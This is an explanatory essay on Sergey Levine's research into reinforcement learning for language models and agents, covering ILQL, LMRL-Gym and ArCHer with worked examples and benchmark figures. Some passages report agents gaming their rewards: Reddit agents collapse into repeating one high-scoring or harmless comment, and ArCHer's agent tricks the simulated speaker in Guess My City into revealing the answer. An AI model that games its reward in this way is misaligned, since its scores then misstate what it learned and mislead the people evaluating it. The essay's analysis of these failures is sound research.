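# Sergey Levine's work on reinforcement learning for language models and agents

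## Why Levine wants language models to pursue goals

Sergey Levine is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. He earned his doctorate from Stanford in 2014. Much of his research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions instead of from examples of correct ones. Since 2022 he has also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models get most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in vast amounts of human writing.

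Levine argued that language models should pursue goals in a newsletter essay, *Offline RL and Large Language Models* ("RL" is reinforcement learning). The undated essay is almost certainly from the winter of 2022–23. It describes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, as recent. In April 2026, a newsletter directory page, Reletter's *Learning and Control*, listed the essay as three years old. Levine also discussed ChatGPT and offline reinforcement learning on a podcast, TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2023*, on January 16, 2023. He was therefore writing almost two years before the first well-known "reasoning" models, which matters for judging some of his claims.

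### Reinforcement learning in a support conversation

Suppose a company wants a language model to handle technical support. An angry customer writes in about a flickering screen, caused by a faulty display driver. The model and the customer exchange messages until the screen works or the customer gives up.

The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Li (2023) points out in *Iterative improvements from feedback for language models* that a language model is already a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). In the support case, counting a whole message as one action is easier. The *reward* is a number whose total over the interaction training is meant to maximize. Here it is 1 if the screen ends up working and 0 if it doesn't.

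A reward that arrives only at the end says nothing directly about the messages in the middle. Working out which of them earned it is called credit assignment, and value functions are one way of doing it. A *value function*, V, predicts the total future reward from a given situation. A *Q-function*, Q, predicts it for one particular action in that situation. Say the model has two replies to the angry opening message. One time in three it apologizes and asks a friendly question, and 60% of those conversations end with a working screen, so Q is 0.6. Two times in three it curtly tells the customer to restart the computer, and Q is 0.3. V is the average over what the policy does: ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.4. The *advantage* of an action is Q minus V, which comes to +0.2 for the friendly question and −0.1 for the curt instruction. Training would therefore make the friendly question more common, even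 though it does nothing for the driver. (Levine measures advantage against the average of what people in the recorded data wrote, so that it shows how far an action beats typical human behavior.)

*Offline* learning uses a fixed set of recorded interactions, such as the company's archive of old support chats. In *online* learning, the model holds new conversations during training and learns from how they turn out.

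Training can also look at one reply by itself (*single-turn*) or at a sequence of replies for their joint outcome (*multi-turn*). Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, write the difference as two objectives. Single-turn training maximizes the expected value of r(a), the score of one response *a*. Multi-turn training maximizes the expected value of

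Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), summed over the turns t = 0 to T − 1,

where sₜ is the situation at turn t, aₜ the action taken there, R the reward, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less. With only one turn (T = 1), the sum shrinks to the single-turn score.

### What text prediction leaves out

Levine argues that a model trained only to predict text has no incentive to succeed at anything. It favors the right answer to a math problem only because right answers are more common than wrong ones in its training data. The training objective rewards sounding like a human answer just as much as being correct. He compares such a model to an architect too busy with the Greco-Roman style of the columns to check that the building will stand. A customer support model trained this way would be about as curt, and about as often wrong, as the employees whose chats it was trained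 on.

This is an accurate account of pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe that stage as behavioral cloning, meaning supervised training to copy recorded behavior. But the account no longer describes finished models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025, learned from a reward that a program computed by checking its answers against fixed rules, so a wrong answer lost reward however human it sounded. On balance this supports Levine, since the improvement came from reinforcement learning, but it covers only part of what he wanted. Zhang and colleagues class rewards for a verifiably correct response as single-turn training, where the episode ends as soon as the model has answered. Such training can reward a model for diagnosing the driver correctly without rewarding it for keeping the customer in the conversation long enough to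 hear the diagnosis.

Prediction is not the same as doing the job, but Levine thinks a predictor is a useful component because it models people, or most literally "the buttons that human beings press on keyboards". A reinforcement learning system could use it to plan, by trying out candidate messages and predicting how the customer would respond to each. The system could also build a value function on the model's internal representations, which ought to contain concepts such as a customer's mood, because mood helps to predict what someone types next.

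Levine made a stronger version of this argument in June 2025. *Language Models in Plato's Cave* suggests that language models may owe their abilities to copying the results of human thinking, without having the learning process by which people came to understand the world. He offers this as an alternative to the view that the models learn as minds do. He thinks it would also explain why models that predict video have not produced comparable results, since they have no ready-made human representations to copy. If this hypothesis is right, a pretrained model is a good place to look for an understanding of irate customers, but skills that no person has must come from somewhere else, which leaves a large role for reinforcement learning. Levine concedes that the model of people also has gaps. For example, customers who close the chat window without typing anything leave no text to learn from.

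### Preferences and goals

Levine distinguishes his proposal from the reinforcement learning OpenAI had already used on ChatGPT. In preference tuning, people compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the policy toward the kind they prefer. He calls this a great step, but a different problem from choosing actions for their later effects. His evidence is that ChatGPT gave uncannily good answers but almost never asked a clarifying question. A clarifying question is useful because of the reply it gets, and training that scores each output separately cannot capture that value.

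His model for the alternative is the recommendation engine, which learns from clicks without anyone stating a preference. He imagines a tutor whose reward is the student's score on an exam taken after the lesson. (Such a reward could serve worse ends too, and Levine warns in the same essay about persuasive and deceptive bots.)

The contrast is useful, but it combines two separate differences, what the reward measures and how many turns training takes into account. Raters could judge a whole support conversation, so preference tuning can cover many turns, while a goal may involve only a single answer that a program checks. Preference tuning over whole conversations might be enough to get a model to ask clarifying questions, since raters would presumably like the question that led to the fix. An outcome reward is needed when nobody can tell from reading the conversation whether it worked, as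 with the tutor.

Research has since moved very close to Levine's position. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe a shift from preference tuning on single responses to "agentic" reinforcement learning, in which a language model acts over many steps, uses tools and sees only part of its surroundings. Their multi-turn objective is the one his argument requires. When they outline the survey, they list applications in search, operating graphical interfaces, writing code, mathematical reasoning and systems of several agents, but not tutoring a student or calming a customer, the uses Levine put first.

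### Learning from records instead of practice

Reinforcement learning can need impractically large amounts of interaction, even when it starts from a good pretrained model. Levine accepts this for a company that trains one very general model once, but he thinks repeating it for every application is infeasible. In the support case, the model would also be practicing on real customers, many of whom would get bad help while it learned. But people already do most of these jobs, if imperfectly, and leave records that offline learning could use, such as teachers' answers to students on forums, salespeople's chats with buyers, and support experts' troubleshooting sessions. Levine still includes online practice in the summary of a keynote talk, where he describes first extracting a good policy from existing data and then improving it with online interaction as needed.

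The field has relied much more on practice than Levine expected. Zhang and colleagues report that proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy, became the dominant algorithm for aligning language models. PPO is an on-policy method: it learns only from data the current policy has just produced, so the model has to keep generating new attempts. This became practical for two reasons. First, much of the reward now comes from automatic checks such as unit tests, small programs that test whether code works, which take computing time but not people's time. Second, companies trained general models at great expense, which Levine had exempted from his objection. Zhang and colleagues note that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 drew attention partly because their gains carried over between domains, which spreads the cost of one training run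 over many uses.

Offline training is still attractive because it takes less computation. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call online reinforcement learning important for code models but slow and computationally demanding, because the model must write programs and have them checked. They trained on existing code datasets instead and found clear improvements, especially for small models and hard problems. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports steady gains in reasoning from a simpler offline method that also uses less computation, and leaves the remaining gap to online training for later work. These results support Levine on computation but are weak evidence about conversation, because neither setting requires the model to anticipate another person's reactions.

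The evidence closer to Levine's own proposal is less encouraging, and it comes from his own group. About two years after the essay, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) wrote in *Q-SFT* that value-based methods for multi-turn tasks had "proven particularly challenging to scale" to large language models when they learn offline or from other policies' data, which is the combination the essay recommends.

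Levine's argument from cost is strongest where success depends on a real person, because a unit test can't check whether a customer will lose patience. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse and compare alternatives but gives it no new information about the world. He was talking mainly about robots, but the same limit applies if a developer has a second language model play the customer. The simulated customer loses patience only where that model already predicts real customers would, and if the prediction is wrong, the support model will learn to handle customers who behave differently from real ones.

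### Doing better than every expert in the archive

Levine claims in his essay that offline learning can produce a support agent better than any of the people it learned from. He imagines an archive from several experts, one friendly and another technically skilled. An agent that copied each expert in the situations they handled best would be friendly with irate customers and technical with hard problems. But if no expert had ever successfully handled an irate customer with a hard problem, the agent would have no example to copy.

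Three invented conversations show how a value function can overcome this problem. In the first, the friendly expert asks an angry customer about their day and the customer's mood improves, but the expert then gives a wrong answer and the screen stays broken. In the second, the skilled expert guides a calm customer through a long driver repair, and the repair works. In the third, the skilled expert starts the repair immediately with an angry customer, who leaves.

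Filtered behavioral cloning copies only the most successful records, so it would keep the second conversation and discard the other two, which contain everything the archive has about anger. A method that learns values keeps all three. From the second, it learns that the repair has a Q of 1 when the customer is calm. It then updates its estimate for the friendly question with a Bellman backup, which adds the reward received at that step to the estimated value of the next situation. The question earned 0 directly, but it led to a calm customer, a situation worth 1 to a policy that will then do the repair. Leaving out γ, the question gets a Q of 0 + 1 = 1, even though the conversation it came from failed. Starting the repair while the customer is angry gets a Q of 0. The resulting policy asks about the customer's day and then fixes the driver, a sequence that appears nowhere in the archive.

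This works under two conditions, and real archives may not meet either. First, the model has to recognize that the customer who has calmed down in the first conversation is in much the same situation as the calm customer in the second. Levine relies on pretraining for that. Second, the good mood must help cause the repair's success. Levine makes the weaker claim that good moods are "correlated with task success". If the calm customers in the archive mostly had easy faults, the value function would attribute to their mood successes that were due to the easy faults, and the agent would spend its time on pleasantries. Li cites 2023 work by Lampinen and colleagues on this kind of passive learning. They found that a passive learner can pick up strategies for discovering causes, but that active learning does better. Confounding, where a hidden third factor produces the correlation, remains a difficulty.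 An online learner could try being friendly to customers with hard faults and see whether it helped.

Levine hedges the claim with "in principle" when he applies it to the support desk, which is a thought experiment. He writes more confidently that offline learning in general often improves significantly on the best behavior in its data. The experiments he could point to used implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which he and colleagues had introduced in June 2022 in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. He did not consider the tasks in those experiments especially challenging.

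### His doubts, and what he has said since

Levine ends the essay with two worries about his own proposal. One is that much of what matters in a conversation is hidden in the speakers' minds. Two customers may both type "ok" when one is patient and the other is about to leave. If the repair would succeed 80% of the time with the first and 20% with the second, and they are equally common, the best value estimate for that text is 0.5, which is wrong for both. A model that reads the whole history may be able to tell them apart. Levine thought it was still an open question how well existing algorithms would handle this problem at large scale.

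He also worries that some tasks may not have enough data. His group had applied offline methods to datasets of tens of thousands of interactions, which are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. But some tasks have only a handful of complete dialogues on record, and others may be complex enough to need orders of magnitude more data than his group used. He could not say how far pretraining would make up for the missing data. He suggested that one solution might be to use reinforcement learning in pretraining itself, on data from many tasks at once.

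By September 2025 his emphasis had shifted. Patel said that Levine had once lectured on the advantages of reinforcement learning over imitation, while his company's robot models learned purely by imitation. Levine answered that learning from one's own experience takes far too long without prior knowledge, and that language models had shown that next-token prediction should come first and reinforcement learning afterwards. He was also less attached to value functions. He said that good decisions require comparing what would happen under different actions, and that a learned simulator or a reward model could be used for this as well as a value function could. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, he said the role of reinforcement learning from a robot's own experience was to raise reliability from 95% to 100%, which he called an unsolved problem. That is a narrower role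 than the essay gave it, though he was speaking of robots.

Patel also asked why chatbots with so many users were not already learning every job from their conversations. Levine thought this was "very close to working" and said developers already do a version of it, with people in the loop, when they study their models' behavior and correct it. In his view, the hard part is getting a reliable training signal from the conversations. A robot can see that it has folded a shirt badly and try again, but a person may never find out that an assistant's answer was wrong. In the support chat, the customer might say thanks and log off an hour before the screen starts flickering again.

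## Learning from recorded conversations: Implicit Language Q-Learning

In Levine's support-desk example, the agent chooses between two or three replies, so their values are easy to calculate. A GPT-family language model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and an archive of conversations contains only a few of those tokens at any given point in a conversation. Snell, Levine and colleagues designed ILQL for these conditions in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. ILQL treats each token, rather than each message, as an action, and h stands for the text so far.

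### The trouble with untried words

In ordinary Q-learning, the Bellman backup values the next situation, h′, by its best action, so the target for Q(h, a) is r + γ max Q(h′, a′). In offline training, this maximum is unreliable because the network produces a value for every possible next token, including the thousands that nobody in the archive used there, and its values for those are guesses. If all of those tokens are really worth 0.5 and the guesses are off by up to 0.3 in either direction, the maximum will be close to 0.8, because the largest of many noisy guesses is nearly always an overestimate.

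An offline learner can't try the overrated word, get a poor result and correct the estimate, as an online learner would, so the next Bellman backup passes the error on to the preceding situation. This is still a standard concern. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives it as the reason offline methods commonly steer the policy toward actions that the data support, or lower the estimated values of other actions.

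ILQL takes its main remedy from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine tested on simulated robots in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). While learning values, IQL never looks up the value of an action missing from the dataset. It trains a separate function, V, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions, and uses r + γV(h′) in the backup instead of the maximum.

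### Expectile regression

V comes from a lopsided version of squared error. For each recorded action, let u = Q − V. The penalty is

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. Actions better than V therefore have weight τ, and actions worse than V have weight 1 − τ. The V that makes the average penalty smallest is the *τ-expectile*. At τ = 0.5 it is just the mean.

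If two equally common actions have Q-values of 0 and 1, the average penalty is proportional to (1 − τ)V² + τ(1 − V)². It is smallest where (1 − τ)V = τ(1 − V), which gives V = τ. With τ = 0.9, V is 0.9, close to the better action's value of 1, without any search for the better action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action the data support. In practice, a very high τ makes the optimization harder, so they treat τ as a setting to tune.

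How good the approximation is depends on how common the good action is. If the action worth 1 makes up a share p of the records and the rest are worth 0, the same calculation gives

V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)).

With τ = 0.9, a good action that people took one time in ten gives a V of 0.5, and one they took one time in a hundred gives about 0.08. So expectile regression can learn what the better experts in an archive do fairly often, but an excellent reply that almost nobody used will barely raise V.

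IQL needs both V and Q because results depend on luck as well as on the agent's actions. Suppose restarting the computer fixes the screen half the time, for reasons the support agent can't influence. An expectile over the outcomes would value that advice at 0.9, as if the agent could control whether the restart worked. IQL therefore trains Q with ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes and gives 0.5. It uses the expectile only to train V, where it is taken over actions rather than outcomes.

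### From values to text

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents IQL as three steps: learn V by expectile regression, learn Q from backups that use V, and then train a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage. ILQL changes the last step. It keeps a model that has learned to imitate the archive, π_data, and adjusts that model's probabilities at the moment of writing:

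π(a|h) ∝ π_data(a|h) · exp(β(Q(h, a) − V(h))).

Suppose the imitation model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their advantages are −1 and +1. With β = 1, the first becomes 0.6 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.22 and the second 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.83. At β = 0 the model only imitates, while at β = 4 it picks the second token more than 99.9% of the time. A developer can change β without retraining.

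This shortcut partly brings back the problem IQL had avoided. IQL's weighted copying uses Q only for recorded actions, whereas ILQL's formula uses Q for the entire vocabulary, even though the backups have trained it only on tokens that somebody wrote. Snell and colleagues therefore add another loss that lowers Q for tokens absent from the data. The imitation model is a second safeguard, since a token to which it assigns very low probability needs a very large advantage to be chosen.

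Having a value for each token is useful partly because people can inspect the values. In his essay, Levine shows a Reddit comment scored by an agent that had learned to avoid toxic language. The agent gives the word "censor" a negative advantage. He takes this as a sign only that the agent has learned that the word is bad for its reward, not that it knows what censoring is.

### One round of improvement or many

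With τ = 0.5, ILQL is a *single-step* method, which Snell and colleagues use as a baseline. V is then the average result of what people in the archive went on to do, and the policy improves on their behavior once, when the formula above favors the tokens with the highest advantages. With a higher τ, the improvement is *multi-step* because each backup is computed as if the later choices will be good, and repeated backups carry that assumption toward the start of the conversation.

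Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with sentences that begin "The movie was" or "The movie wasn't". Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose the reward is for sounding positive. In the archive, people who wrote "The movie was" went on to "terrible" 80% of the time, for a reward of 0, and to "wonderful" 20% of the time, for a reward of 1. Everyone who wrote "The movie wasn't" finished with "bad", which earns 0.5. A single-step method values "was" at 0.2 and "wasn't" at 0.5, so it favors "wasn't" and ends up with faint praise. With τ = 0.9, "was" is worth about 0.69, and the model can go on to write "wonderful". (With τ = 0.7 it would be worth only 0.37, and the model would still favor "wasn't".)

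To test this, Snell and colleagues built a synthetic dataset for Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns after each guess which letters were right. The dataset has the same trap as the movie example, in which the best play is possible only from the position with the worse average result. ILQL did better than the single-step version, as the theory predicts. Since they designed the data to contain the trap, the result confirms that the algorithm works but doesn't show how often such traps occur in real conversations.

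Results from robotics suggest that this varies a lot. Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with a single-step method on six simulated mazes, where the data contained few or no good complete routes and the learner had to join pieces of different ones. IQL's scores totaled 378, against 125 for the single-step method, which scored zero on both of the largest mazes. On nine walking and running tasks, where many of the recorded attempts were already nearly optimal, IQL totaled 692 and the single-step method 685.

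Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, had argued for stopping after one step of policy improvement. Their single-step method beat the published results of repeated improvement on a large part of the same benchmark, and was simpler and less sensitive to its settings. They argue that repeated improvement does worse because value estimates are noisy for a policy other than the one that produced the data, and repeatedly optimizing against them magnifies the noise. IQL is less exposed to this problem than the methods they criticized because its value estimates never depend on a newly trained policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes IQL as a one-step method, though it notes that IQL's value updates, unlike those of other one-step methods, allow it to improve on the recorded behavior.

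In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) suspected that text is more like the running tasks than the mazes, because responses offer little to join together. Two routes through a maze can cross, but once two texts differ, adding more words never makes them identical again. If so, the best available response already appears whole in the data, and a method that copies the most successful examples can find it. In the movie example, filtered behavioral cloning would keep "The movie was wonderful" and discard the rest, so the example supports multi-step values over single-step ones but gives no reason to learn values at all.

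To do this, the model has to find matching situations in different conversations, like the two calm customers in the support archive. There are more chances to find a match in a whole conversation than in a single response.

Sodhi and colleagues tested ILQL on single responses in three datasets of booking and customer service dialogues. The reward was 1 if a response was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had written, and 0 otherwise. They found ILQL more effective at ranking responses written by an imitation model than at writing its own. They attributed this to ILQL training a critic but not an actor. Simpler offline methods, including filtered behavioral cloning, raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5% over plain imitation. The study is useful evidence from outside Levine's group about ILQL as a text generator, but it doesn't show whether ILQL can outperform the human agents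 it learns from, because paraphrasing their responses earned the maximum reward.

### Asking better questions

The test closest to Levine's argument was Visual Dialogue, in which the agent asks questions about a picture it can't see, and the answers are used to identify it. A trained model answered the questions in place of a person. Snell and colleagues used the same recorded dialogues with three different rewards. The standard one rewarded identifying the right picture, the second also penalized questions that drew a yes or no, and the third also penalized those that drew other uninformative replies, such as "I don't know".

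On the standard reward, ILQL did slightly worse than filtered fine-tuning (filtered behavioral cloning applied to a pretrained model), scoring −5.21 against −5.07, where closer to zero is better. The people in the dataset were presumably already asking reasonable questions, which left little for reinforcement learning to improve.

With the penalty for yes-or-no answers, ILQL moved ahead of filtered fine-tuning, scoring −5.57 against −7.48. Plain fine-tuning on all the dialogues scored −10.85. ILQL's score was only 0.36 lower than on the standard reward, while filtered fine-tuning's was 2.41 lower. ILQL's drop includes both the penalties for the yes-or-no questions it still asked and any loss in how well it identified the picture.

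A likely reason is that filtering keeps or discards whole dialogues. If people mix open questions with yes-or-no questions, few dialogues contain only open ones, so copying the best dialogues still copies many bad questions. ILQL can learn from a good question in an otherwise poor dialogue. The result supports Levine's claim that a model can learn from recorded conversations alone to choose its words based on the reply they will get. It also shows the advantage of offline learning when the goal differs from that of the people who were recorded.

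But the task needed very little foresight. The penalty comes as soon as the other speaker answers, and the first words of a question often predict the kind of answer it will get. A question that starts with "what color" tends to get a description, and one that starts with "is there" tends to get a yes or no. Learning to avoid "is there" is much easier than learning that small talk now will make a driver repair possible ten messages later.

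### Reddit comments and the cost of a perfect score

Snell and colleagues also trained agents to write Reddit comments, rewarding them either for avoiding toxic language or for attracting upvotes. They chose these rewards because both depend on subjective judgments and so vary widely, even between similar comments. An automatic filter scored toxicity, and because generated comments had no votes, their upvote scores also had to be predicted.

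ILQL and the single-step version both scored a perfect 0.0 on toxicity. For agents trained on the real upvotes of recorded comments, ILQL scored 9.83 and the single-step version 6.23. Judging by these scores alone, multi-step learning greatly improved popularity but did not affect toxicity.

The paper's appendices make both results look less impressive. They report the entropy of the agents' output, a measure of how varied it is. Plain fine-tuning had an entropy of about 130 nats, compared with 2.0 for the best agent on toxicity and 0.18 for the best agent on upvotes. Choosing evenly among about seven comments would give an entropy of 2.0 nats, and at 0.18 the agent was writing almost the same comment every time. An agent can easily avoid toxic language by repeating a few harmless comments, and it can get a high upvote score by repeating one comment that the grader scores highly.

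That comment may also have been toxic. The agents trained on upvotes averaged −5.00 on toxicity, the filter's score for "moderately toxic" text. Since their output hardly varied, such a round average probably means that they kept producing comments the filter put in that category. The upvote reward did not penalize toxicity.

The toxicity result holds up in a fairer comparison. When ILQL's comments were about as varied as those from filtered fine-tuning, ILQL scored −0.12 against −0.74. If all the toxic comments were of the moderate kind, roughly 2% of ILQL's comments and 15% of those from filtered fine-tuning would contain toxic language. The upvote gain, by contrast, appeared only when variety collapsed. The exponential in ILQL's formula makes such a collapse easy, because a large β turns even small differences in estimated value into near certainty at every token.

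### A small model and an imperfect archive

All of these experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters that was already far behind the best models of 2022. Levine expected pretraining to supply concepts such as a customer's mood, and a model this small is a weak test of that. A larger model might recognize more situations as similar and so learn more from the same archive. It would also take more compute to train, and ILQL already took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

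Snell and colleagues caution against expecting much when the recorded behavior is highly suboptimal. One reason is that a rare good action hardly raises V unless τ is very close to 1. Another is that the imitation model gives that action a low probability. In a support archive where one agent in a hundred knows how to calm people down, ILQL could easily fail to learn what that agent does. The company would probably do better to find that agent and collect more of their conversations.

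## Learning over many turns: LMRL-Gym, ArCHer and their successors

Visual Dialogue tested ILQL on conversation but required very little planning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues, including Levine, built *LMRL Gym* (2025), a benchmark of eight tasks, to test planning over many turns. They released a first version in 2023. Five tasks are text games: a maze, finding the way around a house, Wordle, chess and chess endgames. In the other three, the agent talks to a second language model to guess an object (Twenty Questions), guess a city (Guess My City) or sell a car (Car Dealer).

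### Good at mazes, worse at conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues designed the maze to require *trajectory stitching*, joining parts of different recorded interactions, as the support agent did with the two calm customers. They divided the maze into three regions and kept every recorded route inside one of them, so only routes that start in the goal's region reach it. The maze also makes credit assignment hard, because about 85% of the recorded moves are random. An agent that copies the successful routes will copy their random moves too, and will learn nothing about the other two regions.

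Scores range from 0 for the worst possible result to 100 for the best, with 50 as the average of the recorded data. The 2023 version gives these results, among others:

| Task | Filtered behavioral cloning | Monte Carlo values | ILQL | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, fully observed | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| House, fully observed | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
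| Chess endgames | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

The Monte Carlo method is a single-step method that trains its values to predict the total reward that followed in each record, without Bellman backups. ILQL easily beats it in the maze, where stitching is essential, but does worse than it on all three conversation tasks, which are closest to what Levine wanted.

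The size of these losses is uncertain. On Guess My City, the average raw rewards are −11.2 for Monte Carlo and −12.5 for ILQL, a difference of about one question per game. On the stated scale, those would be scores of about 87 and 81 rather than the published 88 and 75, so the true gap is about half as large. For Car Dealer, the paper's list of raw results repeats the published scores, which suggests that nobody converted them to the scale. The order of the two methods is the same either way.

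Hidden information made tasks harder for every method. When the maze agent could see only the walls around it, not its own position, ILQL's score fell from 99.9 to 76.3. This is a simple version of Levine's worry that customers may type the same words in different moods.

PPO did best on chess endgames, winning 88% of them, compared with 69% for Monte Carlo and 57% for ILQL. But its performance sometimes improved for a while and then collapsed, especially in the maze, and Abdulhai and colleagues could not explain why.

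The conversation scores also depend on simulated speakers. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of the first thousand conversations for each guessing game, and smaller models trained on those produced 100,000 more. A small model also answers the agent's questions during testing. Abdulhai and colleagues accept some loss of realism because training and testing on real people would be too slow. Sixteen volunteers found the Monte Carlo agent's conversations about as natural as GPT's, but a simulated buyer can sound natural and still buy cars for unrealistic reasons.

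GPT-4, given only a prompt and some examples, beat every trained agent on the two guessing games. The trained agents were versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing training methods than for deciding whether to train a small model or prompt a large one.

### What counts as one action?

ILQL's trouble with conversation may come from treating every token as an action. The alternative is to treat a whole message, or utterance, as one action. Snell and colleagues had compared the two in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, using Visual Dialogue with the penalty for yes-or-no answers. The token-level version scored higher than an utterance-level version of ILQL and ran about four times faster. The utterance-level version had to write several complete questions and rank them, while the token-level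 version could steer each question as it wrote it.

The utterance-level version also lacked the extra loss that lowers the values of untried tokens, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of working at the utterance level. When well tuned, CHAI, an earlier utterance-level method from Levine's group, scored about the same as ILQL, but it was more sensitive to its settings and less than half as fast.

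*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) argues that treating each token as an action becomes a bad choice as conversations get longer. If an agent writes ten messages of 30 tokens each, a token-level method treats them as 300 actions, and each Bellman backup propagates the final reward back by only one action. On one of the paper's tasks, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge, while filtered behavioral cloning took less than a day. This may also be why Monte Carlo values did better in conversation, since they are learned directly from the final result at every token.

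Treating messages as actions reduces the 300 steps to ten, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens, so no method can search them all. CHAI instead has a fixed imitation model propose a few messages and chooses among them, so the agent can never do better than the best of those proposals.

### ArCHer's two levels

ArCHer uses both kinds of action. A critic learns the values of whole messages, and an actor learns to write them token by token. (Levine advised the project, and Aviral Kumar proposed the idea.) Let s be the conversation so far, a the agent's message, r the reward and s′ the conversation after the other speaker has replied. The critic's training minimizes the average of

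(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²,

which is the error in a Bellman backup across one full turn. V is trained to match the average Q of the messages that the current actor would write in that situation.

The actor writes the message as tokens a₁, a₂, and so on. Its training maximizes the average of

A(s, a) · Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), with A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the support example, this objective would make every token in the friendly question more likely, because its advantage was +0.2, and would make the curt instruction less likely, because its advantage was −0.1. The procedure is nearly the same as ordinary preference tuning, except that each message's score comes from the critic's estimate of its long-term effect rather than a model of what raters like. Developers can therefore reuse much of their existing single-turn code.

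The critic is off-policy, so it can keep learning from old conversations. If a customer calmed down after a friendly question last month, that exchange is still useful evidence after the agent changes. Only the value of having a calm customer needs updating, and ArCHer updates V based on what the current actor would write next. PPO, by contrast, discards each batch of conversations after using it. ArCHer's actor can also train without new interactions by writing new messages for stored conversations, which the critic then scores.

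ArCHer gives every token in a message the same credit, even if only one phrase made the message effective. To address this drawback, Zhou and colleagues offer an optional second value function that predicts the message's advantage from the tokens written so far, so that training can compare the actual advantage with the prediction. It helped a lot on Guess My City, where questions are longer and more varied.

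They also prove bounds on the squared error of the critic's estimated advantages. In the worst case, the bound is γ√L times larger for a token-level critic than for an utterance-level one, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a message. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, it is 7.6 times larger. These are upper limits, so a real token-level critic won't necessarily be 7.6 times less accurate, but they give a reason to expect the benefit of utterance-level critics to grow with message length.

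### How much ArCHer gained

The main result is from Twenty Questions, where the agent gets −1 for each question that isn't the correct guess, so a score of −20 means it never found the word. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 games to score above −17, while PPO needed more than 100,000. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ArCHer is at least 100 times more sample-efficient.

That ratio should not be generalized. A score of −17 is barely better than −17.3, the average of the recorded games. PPO also did much better in LMRL-Gym, where it reached −14.9 with at most 100,000 samples. That experiment used a larger model and a different simulated answerer, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that PPO's disadvantage depends heavily on the setup. The better evidence for ArCHer is that it kept improving with more data and finished ahead of filtered behavioral cloning and CHAI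 on four of five tasks.

One of these was WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent searches for a requested product and earns up to 1 point depending on how closely its purchase matches the request. A GPT-2 model trained with ArCHer beat GPT-3.5 with either of two established prompting methods. GPT-2 had the advantage of training on the same 100 shopping requests used for the comparison. One of the prompting methods also worked much worse with the available version of GPT-3.5 than with the retired model it was designed for.

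To see whether the method works with larger models, Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Mistral 7B. Mistral learned much faster than GPT-2 and didn't need an initial round of supervised training. But they tested it only on a version of Twenty Questions with ten possible words, so four well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one.

The agents also exploited weaknesses in the simulated speakers. In Guess My City, ArCHer's agent learned to trick the other model into naming the city, so Zhou and colleagues replaced any answer that contained the name with a refusal. Even then, some conversations degenerated into the agent asking "Is the city you are from London" several times in one message. A high reward in this task therefore does not prove that the agent learned to ask good questions.

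ArCHer can also learn offline, which is closer to Levine's original proposal. With the actor's training unchanged, the agent failed completely, scoring −20. This was the problem of untried words again, since nothing kept the actor's messages close to the data. Adding an imitation loss raised the score to −15.3. The best version copied recorded messages, giving more weight to those with high advantages, as IQL does. It scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered behavioral cloning.

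The same experiment tested whether multi-step improvement helps. Replacing IQL's optimistic values with single-step ones lowered the best score only from −14.1 to −14.5. Zhou and colleagues take this drop as evidence for multi-step learning, but the single-step version kept most of the gain over filtered cloning.

ArCHer still needed thousands of interactions. Zhou and colleagues say that learning from live conversations with people would have to work with about 100.

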